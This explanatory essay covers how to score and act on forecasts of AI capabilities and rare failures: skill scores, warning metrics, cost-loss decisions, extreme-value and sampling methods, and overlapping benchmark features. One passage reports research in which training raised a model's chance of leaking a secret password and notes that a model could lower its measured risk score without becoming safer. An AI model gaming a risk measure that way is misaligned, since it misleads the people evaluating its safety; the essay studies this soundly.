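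Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a longer record, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions resolved "yes". Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. A critic had called the platform's performance on such questions "near chance", and Metaculus replied that saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Against that reference, the community's skill is 17%. If half the questions resolved "yes", always forecasting the base rate would also score 0.25, and 17% would be a fair measure. If only 20% did, the base rate would score 0.16 and the community's skill would be −29%. Skill measured against the base rate is zero when the base rate is about 29% or 71%, and positive between them.

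Luck can also greatly affect a score based on 64 questions. In a simulation by Metaculus, even perfectly calibrated community forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast general events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41 for the top system). This means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

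Better evidence that AI systems match superforecasters on general questions still wouldn't show that they can forecast AI capabilities. A base rate for protests or share prices can be calculated from a long history, but a new dangerous capability has no history to use. Superforecasters are also a poor standard of comparison here, since they were among those who underestimated AI progress the most in Todd's review. AI forecasters have made the same mistake, according to Astral Codex Ten, which cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 in which top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

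## Rare outcomes and the decision to act on a warning

A developer who uses a forecasting tool has to decide how to act on its forecasts, such as whether to discard a dataset or delay a release. The simplest method is to choose a cut-off and treat every forecast above it as a warning. If the danger is rare, most of the warnings will be wrong, even when the tool is good at distinguishing dangerous cases from safe ones.

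### Why most warnings of rare events are wrong

Suppose a tool warns about 80% of dangerous cases (its *hit rate*) and 10% of safe ones (its *false-alarm rate*). Out of 1,000 cases with a base rate of 20%, 200 are dangerous, and the tool catches 160 of them. It also raises false alarms on 80 of the 800 safe cases. Its *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct, is therefore 160 / 240, or 67%.

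If the base rate is 2%, only 20 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous. The tool catches 16 and raises 98 false alarms, so its precision is 16 / 114, or 14%. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate:

precision = *Hb* / (*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

The rule is easier to follow in odds. A warning multiplies the odds of danger by *H* / *F*, which is 8 for this tool. At a base rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1. At 2%, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49. The warning is equally strong evidence in both cases, but danger was much less likely to begin with in the second.

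The AUROC is 0.85 at both base rates, so it doesn't reflect this difference. For a tool that gives only yes-or-no answers, it is the average of *H* and 1 − *F*. To reach 67% precision at the 2% base rate with the same hit rate, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.8%. That improvement would raise the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.90.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives a real example. The centre forecast five days ahead whether more than 20 millimetres of rain or snow would fall in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The forecasts had an AUROC of about 0.83 but a Brier skill score of only 6%.

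### Scores for yes/no warnings

Meteorologists have several scores for warnings of rare events. Three common ones are:

- The *Peirce score* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.
- The *Heidke score* is a skill score for the percentage correct. Its reference is the same number of warnings issued at random.
- The *critical success index* is the number of correct warnings divided by the total number of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. It leaves out the easy "no" forecasts that made Finley's tornado record look so good.

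Perfect warnings score 1 on all three. Two of the scores date from the dispute over Finley's forecasts: Gilbert suggested what is now the critical success index in his 1884 reply, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce published his score the same year. For the tool with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the scores are:

| Base rate | Precision | Peirce | Heidke | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
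| 20% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Heidke score and the critical success index fall toward zero as the event becomes rarer, even though the tool's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The Peirce score doesn't change, so it doesn't show that fewer than one warning in a hundred is now right.

In practice the Peirce score usually falls towards zero too. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, considered forecasters who issue warnings in proportion to the number of events. These forecasters' false-alarm rate falls towards zero as events become rarer. In real weather forecasts the hit rate also falls towards zero, and so do all three scores. People may then wrongly conclude that no system can forecast rare events.

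The score that Stephenson and colleagues proposed instead doesn't collapse, but a forecaster can get a perfect result by always warning. Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, fixed this with a new index:

EDI = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

The index runs from −1 to 1, and random warnings score 0. It depends only on *H* and *F*, so a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it. In Ferro and Stephenson's example, a system has a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the 2008 score falls from 0.59 to 0.34, while the new index stays at 0.67. A second, symmetric version also gives the same result if the analyst swaps the labels "event" and "non-event".

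For very rare events, the index measures how quickly the hit rate falls as the event becomes rarer. For rainfall forecasts at an observatory in Scotland, the index levelled off at about two-thirds, which means the hit rate fell by about 37% each time the event became ten times rarer. With random warnings, it would have fallen by 90%.

Ferro and Stephenson say analysts should first adjust the cut-off so that there are as many warnings as events. The tool in the table issues about 100 warnings per event at a base rate of 0.1%, so it would need a much higher cut-off. The indices also can't make up for a shortage of cases. With only five dangerous events, one more hit raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

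### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts after a disaster, when they ask who predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Prosecutors had tried them for failing to warn the public, and higher courts later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

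They demonstrated this with a simulation in which each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The best possible forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" took the best forecast and added 2.5, when the standard deviation of the outcomes was 1.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
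| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome is most likely to be extreme when its unpredictable part is large. The best forecast can't include that part, so it will usually be too low in the cases the analyst selected.

The same thing happens in the invented example of a tool tested on 100 datasets. On the 20 datasets that caused the failure, a constant forecast of 100% has no error, while the tool's average squared error is 0.54. Over all 100 datasets, the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.80 and the tool has a score of 0.145.

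*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. OpenAI's comparison of its deployment simulation with the previous model's rates had this problem when it counted only the categories whose rates had changed. An inquiry into an AI incident would have the same problem if it looked only for people who had predicted that incident and did not count their other predictions.

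One remedy is to select cases by forecast instead, for example by checking every case in which a tool gave a probability above 30%. Another is a weighted score that keeps all the cases but gives more weight to the dangerous range. For forecasts of a hacking benchmark, an analyst could choose several high thresholds, compute Brier scores for the forecast probabilities that each model would exceed them, and average the scores over all the models, including the weak ones. Such a score restored the correct ranking of Lerch and colleagues' forecasters, with 0.018 for the best and 0.575 for the extremist. The weighting may be unnecessary, because in the researchers' first experiments the ordinary log score was usually at least as good at identifying the better of two forecasts.

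The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When most of the variation is predictable, the best forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases. New AI dangers are probably among the harder outcomes to predict, so judging forecasts of them by famous hits and misses is especially unreliable.

### When a forecast should change a decision

To decide whether a forecast is worth acting on, meteorologists use the *cost-loss model*. A precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise follow if the event happened. If the probability of the event is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when

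*p* > *C* / *L*

The cut-off for each decision depends on the consequences, not on the tool. Richardson cites ratios of 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

Suppose a full audit costs 1 unit for each of the 100 datasets and an unprevented failure costs 5, a ratio of 0.20. Auditing every dataset costs 100 units, and so does auditing none, because 20 failures cost 5 units each. The tool's forecasts are 35% for 40 datasets and 10% for the other 60. A developer who follows them audits the 40 and accepts the six failures among the rest, at a total cost of 40 + 30 = 70. A developer with perfect foresight would audit only the 20 harmful datasets, at a cost of 20. The tool saves 30 units out of a possible 80, or 37.5% of the value of perfect foresight.

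Now suppose a failure costs 50 units, so the ratio is 0.02. Auditing everything still costs 100 units. If the developer skipped the 60 datasets with a forecast of 10%, the six failures among them would bring the total to 340. Both of the tool's forecasts are far above 2%, so the developer should audit every dataset, with or without the tool.

| Cost divided by loss | Best policy without the tool | What the tool changes | Share of perfect foresight's value |
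|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Audit all | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.15 | Audit all | Developer skips 60 datasets | 25% |
| 0.20 | Audit all or none | Developer audits only 40 | 37.5% |
| 0.30 | Audit none | Developer audits 40 | 14% |
| 0.50 | Audit none | Nothing | 0% |

The tool has value only if the ratio is between 0.10 and 0.35, the range of its forecasts. Richardson explains that a yes/no forecast has its highest value when the ratio equals the base rate, and that this value is the Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here the score is 14/20 − 26/80 = 0.375.

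Richardson shows that, in this model, Brier skill is the combined value for a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tool's 9.4% combines substantial savings for about a quarter of these users with no savings for the rest. A developer making a particular decision is in one group or the other, so the 9.4% doesn't describe either position well.

The calculation requires calibrated forecasts. If the tool gave 60% and 5% for the same two groups, a developer with a ratio of 0.08 would skip the audits in the lower group. The true risk there is 10%, so following the tool would cost 15% more than auditing everything. Relabelling each forecast with the observed rate for its group would prevent this mistake, given enough past cases to estimate the rates. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that users may also get less value than past results suggest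 if conditions change.

### High stakes and small gains

In the cost-loss model, a larger potential loss can by itself make a modest forecasting tool useless. When the loss in the example rose from 5 units to 50, the cost-loss ratio fell below all the tool's forecasts, so the tool no longer affected the decision. OpenAI's response to Astra fits this pattern, since the company tightened security without first needing a forecast that Astra would probably reach the Critical level.

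High stakes make a small gain valuable if the precaution is also expensive. Delaying the release of a frontier model, for instance, costs far more than an audit. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.20, the tool saves the equivalent of six losses per 100 cases, so if the cost and the loss are both a thousand times larger, the saving is too.

Small gains in skill can also matter when the danger is rare enough for the forecasts to fall on both sides of a low cost-loss ratio. Suppose the base rate is 2% and a tool gives 40% of cases a probability of 3.5% and the rest 1%, both calibrated. Its Brier skill is only 0.8%. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.02, it would still capture 31% of the value of perfect foresight, because the developer could rightly skip precautions for the lower group. This is the best argument for taking tiny gains seriously. But a developer would need about 5,000 independent cases, including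 about 100 failures, for an 80% chance of detecting so small a gain, and nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI failures.

A limited budget can also make a tool useful again. If the developer has staff to audit only 40 of the 100 datasets, choosing at random would find about 8 of the 20 harmful ones, while choosing the tool's upper group would find 14. The ranking helps even when every dataset deserves an audit. In the model, each audit now also means forgoing an audit of another dataset, which raises the ratio until it falls within the range of the forecasts.

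False alarms may do harm beyond prompting unnecessary precautions. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, and finds that assumptions about such penalties often substantially change the conclusions drawn from meteorological skill alone. At a precision of 14%, six warnings in seven are false. Staff who begin to ignore warnings will miss the real one, and a simple ratio of cost to loss does not include this risk.

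A predictor with modest skill therefore matters only for decisions whose cost-loss ratio, including these indirect costs, lies within the range of its forecasts. A developer can check this before paying for a better tool. The check requires rough estimates of the cost and the loss, which are hard to make for a catastrophe, but an estimate within a factor of ten is often enough to show that the ratio is far outside the range.

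### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

For the rarest failures, a developer may have no observed cases to calculate a base rate from. If 1,000 test queries produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 failures in a million queries. OpenAI's deployment simulation has the same limit, because it counts failures in a finite sample of replies.

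Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. A query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and they extrapolate from the queries with the highest chances. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the behaviour. The researchers usually calculated the probability of one specific output, and sometimes sampled many answers.
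2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out values close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note what share of the queries scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

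The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to the theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. In one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and one query in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Extending the line assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

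Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their log-normal reference forecast fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its predictions for extreme ones. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, for forecasts of harmful assistance.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal |
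|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. For the highest probability, the method's error was 29% smaller than the reference's. Its forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance.

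The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method can settle a decision when the forecast risk is thousands of times above or below the relevant ratio, but not when the two are close.

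The log-normal curve is also only one possible reference. A simpler one is the highest probability already seen in testing, which is equivalent to a persistence forecast. It would be too low for most larger sets, but a developer could calculate it without any theory.

The last row of the table concerns a risk that testing individual queries can hide. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

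Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but real deployments can be millions of times larger than a test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, an assumption that would fail if users adapted their queries to get around a model's safeguards.

### Work on tail risk in 2026

The 2025 method needs an accurate probability for each query, and sampling thousands of answers to get one takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling* to reduce the number of answers needed. They altered a model's internal signals so that it misbehaved more often, then sampled answers from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered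 one. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a measurement on one version of a query is a poor guide to the others. They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk among the rest, with good results. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 original queries, and the researchers split it at random, so nearly every query in the second group had another version of itself in the first. This makes the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new queries.

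Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. Their method generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in thinly populated groups, including the groups that seem likely to produce failures, and drops some from crowded groups. It then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

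Both methods need access to a model's internals, at least as the researchers applied them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of 0.1%. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that the results can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often real users will see the behaviour, because an artificial process generates the prompts.

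More efficient sampling doesn't help if the test queries leave out the most dangerous kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe a case where one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. When they applied the extreme-value method to real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. In the original study, where one automated process generated the queries, the rate of underestimates was 34%. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random variation tends to make the forecast too high when the straight-line assumption holds, so consistent underestimates suggest a departure from the line.

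They propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly used a small set of inputs to forecast the highest risks in a large set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In two artificial settings, the squared error on new inputs fell by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

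Training can make a model easier to forecast by making it more dangerous. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a model to keep a password secret. When they trained it without a safeguard against raising the risk, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score. Training could still teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer, where the score doesn't measure it. They checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

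## Whether combining many features improves prediction

A tool can inform more decisions if its calibrated forecasts cover a wider range, and the obvious way to achieve that is to add features. A developer could combine training compute with a dozen test scores and several signals from inside the model. How much this helps depends mainly on how much the features overlap and whether there are enough past cases to learn how to weight them.

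### Independent and overlapping evidence

Suppose 20% of datasets cause a failure, so the odds of failure are 1:4, and a warning sign is three times as common in harmful datasets as in harmless ones. Finding the sign triples the odds to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Finding a second sign that is equally strong and independent of the first triples them again to 9:4, or 69%. Two signs are independent if, among datasets with the same outcome, having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Each tripling adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so independent evidence adds up in log odds. This is why waiting for two independent signals can reduce false alarms.

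If the second sign only repeats the information in the first, the correct probability is still 43%. A forecaster who counts it as separate evidence will say 69%, which is 26 points too high. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features to get the log odds, largely avoids this mistake because fitting it to past cases divides the weight between overlapping features. The second feature then has little effect on accuracy.

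We can calculate the gain. A feature's *separation*, *d*, is the gap between its average in cases with the outcome and its average in the other cases, measured in standard deviations. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*/√2. A separation of 0.5 then gives an AUROC of 0.64.

Now take *k* features that each have separation *d*, with a correlation of *r* between any two of them among cases with the same outcome. Since the features are interchangeable, the best combination is their sum. The gap between the groups' average sums is *kd*, and the variance of the sum is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Squaring the gap and dividing by the variance gives the square of the combined separation:

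*D*² = *kd*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The *k* features are therefore worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The effective number of cases in clustered data follows the same formula. With *d* = 0.5, the AUROC is:

| Number of features | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
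| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

As the number of features with correlation *r* between them grows, their combined value approaches that of 1/*r* independent features. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of features will predict no better than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) applied the result to expert opinion in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. Adding an expert whose opinions correlate with those of the existing experts usually helps very little.

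Correlation can also help when the features are not equally good. For two features, the general formula is

*D*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*rd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the first of two features has a separation of 0.5, the second has none, and their correlation is 0.9. The second feature doesn't predict the outcome on its own, but it mostly measures the noise in the first, so subtracting it raises the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.79. For instance, a score on a hacking test might depend partly on how well a model handles the test software, which a harmless task with the same software would measure.

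*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* gives examples in which the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. The table shows a different pattern because it fixes how well each feature predicts alone, while those examples fix what each predictor contributes after allowing for the other. A developer choosing whether to add a test usually knows only how well it predicts alone, so the table is the better guide.

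### Why AI test scores move together

AI test scores are close to the right-hand side of that table. A common way to measure their overlap is to find the *first principal component*, the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in a set of standard benchmarks. The first, which they interpreted as general capability, explained about 80% alone.

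Newer figures are similar. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, all with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The share depends on the data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half the variance.

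Twelve interchangeable scores with a correlation of 0.79 would provide about as much information as 1.24 independent ones. This estimate is rough because the formula requires the correlation among models with the same outcome, which may be lower than 0.79.

Much of the overlap comes from release dates, because newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two tests will tend to rank an old model below a new one. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that language models learn from overlapping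 internet text and that companies optimise for the same well-known tests.

If models become more specialised, extra tests will add more new information. Krakauer reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the last period includes only four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first would have a large share even if the scores were random. Zhu's larger and later sample suggests that general capability still dominates.

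### What a second number adds to the first

Overlapping scores are still useful, because averaging them reduces noise. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting on earlier models and predicting later ones. The first component of a model's other scores predicted its score on the remaining benchmark with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 10.2 points when predicting from training compute and 14.6 when predicting from release date.

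After the first summary number, the gains get much smaller. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, each time using the other eleven benchmarks:

| Information used | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other scores | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other scores | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 0.800 |

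Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by about 16%. The gain was statistically clear, and it remained when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. But three factors predicted worse than the average with methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well. The test used ordinary cross-validation, in which some of the models used for fitting may be newer than those being predicted, so it doesn't show that the second and third factors would help with future models.

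A single index can miss an ability that grows faster than the rest. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated one general rating, based on users' preferences between chatbots, and converted it into forecasts for January 2026. They predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, assuming well-optimised supporting software. Both forecasts were slightly closer to the results than the median forecasts in the survey of 421 people, but the Cybench forecast was still 16 points too low. Adding a feature specific to hacking could have improved that forecast if the feature measured something the general rating did not.

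### Removing features from the fine-tuning tool

Chen and colleagues' tool for predicting the effects of fine-tuning uses four features, which are the failure's past frequency, the model's starting rate and two ratings of the dataset. The two ratings overlap, because one is specific to the failure in question and the other is the highest specific rating across all 16 kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues removed features in turn, refitted the tool from scratch each time and scored it on the same 426 test cases.

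| Features | AUROC | Brier score | Error removed by restoring what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 | 0.134 | |
| Without the specific rating | 0.802 | 0.133 | −1% |
| Without the broad rating | 0.809 | 0.132 | −2% |
| Without the starting rate | 0.782 | 0.139 | 4% |
| Without both ratings | 0.736 | 0.148 | 9% |
| Without past frequency | 0.655 | 0.165 | 19% |

The last column is a skill score whose reference is the smaller model. Adding either rating to a model that already has the other makes the forecasts very slightly worse, while adding both to a model that has neither removes 9% of the error. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.97, so they are nearly the same feature. Differences of 0.001 or 0.002 are far too small to show that three features are better than four, but they give no reason to include the fourth.

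Reading the dataset raises AUROC by about 0.07 (from 0.736 to 0.802 for the three-feature version). Past frequency matters more, although it requires only a record of earlier runs. Without past frequency, the tool's Brier score of 0.165 is only about 5% better than forecasting the test cases' base rate.

The overlap also produced a misleading weight. In the fitted tool, the broad rating has a weight of +2.40 and the specific rating has a weight of −0.50. Taken literally, the negative weight would mean that data that coherently teaches deception makes deception less likely. When Chen and colleagues checked this by forbidding negative weights, the weight on the specific rating went to zero and the forecasts were as good as before. When features overlap, the sign of one weight may have no meaning by itself.

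A feature's score when used alone can be just as misleading. The starting rate alone ranked the test cases worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.410, yet removing it from the full set of features lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.782. It helped only when the tool already had information on how common each failure was.

Overlapping evidence also soon stopped helping when leading language models were shown how the same dataset had changed weaker models. The first weaker model's result brought most of the improvement, and forecasts became slightly worse after about seven results.

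Chen and colleagues also broke down the variation in outcomes across the training cases, which suggests what kind of feature is missing. Differences between kinds of failure accounted for 8%, differences between datasets for 33%, and differences between models for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular models responding differently to particular datasets, although this figure includes random error in the outcomes. Three of the tool's four features are the same for every model, so the tool can predict little of that 40%. Measuring how a given model responds to a given dataset would probably improve prediction more than adding a third rating of the data.

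### Enough cases, and models like the next one

Each added feature brings a weight to estimate, and errors in the weights become errors in the forecasts. The cost is easiest to see when the features are worthless. In an ordinary regression whose features follow bell curves, adding *p* worthless features to a constant forecast multiplies the expected squared error on new cases by

(*n* − 2) / (*n* − *p* − 2)

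where *n* is the number of past cases. With 100 cases and 20 worthless features, the error rises by 26%. With 2,000 cases, it rises by only 1%. For frontier models the number of cases may be tiny. With the seven systems that have both a compute estimate and a METR measurement, a regression with six features and a constant will normally fit every point exactly, whatever the features are.

Chen and colleagues had 2,336 training cases for four features, which is plenty of data for estimating four weights and enough to try methods that learn curves and interactions. These included random forests, gradient boosting (both of which combine many decision trees) and a small neural network. On the validation cases, which the developers set aside for design choices, these flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the final test cases, they scored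 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

The validation cases came from the 12 weaker models that the tool had learned from, while the test cases came from the five stronger ones. A flexible method can learn details that hold only for the weaker models. Some of those details were probably real, since for three of the four features a statistical test rejected the straight-line relation that logistic regression assumes, but logistic regression still transferred better to the stronger models.

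The developers found a way to anticipate this without using the test cases. They left out each of the 12 weaker models in turn, fitted every method on the other 11 and forecast the missing one. Logistic regression did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, although the other methods were close, at 0.78 to 0.80. The evidence against flexible methods is modest, because the validation set contains three datasets and the test set nine, but it does show that a lead of 0.03 on familiar models is a poor reason to expect a lead on stronger ones.

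### Small gains outside AI

The largest recent comparison comes from a sociology paper, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). It used data collected between birth and age 9 to predict 484 facts about American teenagers and their families at age 15. The data covered 2,121 families and more than 15,000 features. For each outcome, the team trained up to 15,160 models, each using between 1 and 50 automatically selected features.

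Cantrell and colleagues compared the winning model with a regression on one automatically chosen feature. The winning model improved R² by a median of 0.01, and by only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. It did worse than the one-feature regression for 31% of the outcomes, although that regression was among the candidates and the procedure could have chosen it every time. They attribute these losses to the difficulty of picking the best model with this much data.

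Height seemed to be an exception. The winning model explained 62% of the variance in measured height, while the one-feature regression, which used the child's sex, explained 33%. But when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the regression by hand, it also explained 62%. The winning model's large gain had come from comparing it with a weak reference model.

In earthquake research, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) similarly showed that a model with two parameters could predict where aftershocks occur as well as a neural network with 13,451 parameters.

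These results don't prove that complex models will fail to predict AI capabilities. Teenagers' lives may be harder to predict than computer systems, and Cantrell and colleagues say that larger datasets or newer methods might do better. But the comparisons show how easily people can credit a large model with accuracy that one or two features already provide.

### A complex predictor that did better

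A more complex method has improved forecasts of AI training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to use data from the first 20% of a language model's training to predict its accuracy on 66 tasks during the rest. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to the model's average prediction error on text, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future values of that prediction error.

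The predictor was trained on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its advantage was larger on models with up to 12 billion and on one with a different architecture. It also predicted performance on 13 tasks left out of its training better than S-shaped curves fitted to those same tasks. It correctly picked which of two training runs would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

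However, adding many features accounted for only a small part of the gain. Hu and colleagues achieved roughly 90% of the improvement with a version that used only the accuracies so far and the computation between measurements, which implies an error of about 2.15 points. The full version also used the model's prediction errors on 256,000 separate words of text, which removed about 7% of the remaining error. Using the average of those prediction errors instead did not improve on past accuracies alone.

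The 90% reflects two changes. The new predictor is more flexible than the S-shaped curves, and it also uses the accuracies already observed in the run being forecast. Flexibility alone was not enough, since an existing neural network that also reads the early part of a curve, but had learned from artificial curves, did about as well as the S-shaped curves. The new predictor had learned from 9,504 real accuracy curves from 144 training runs. The baselines don't include a persistence forecast. Accuracy on some tasks may barely change after the first 20% of training, and persistence would be hard to beat on those tasks.

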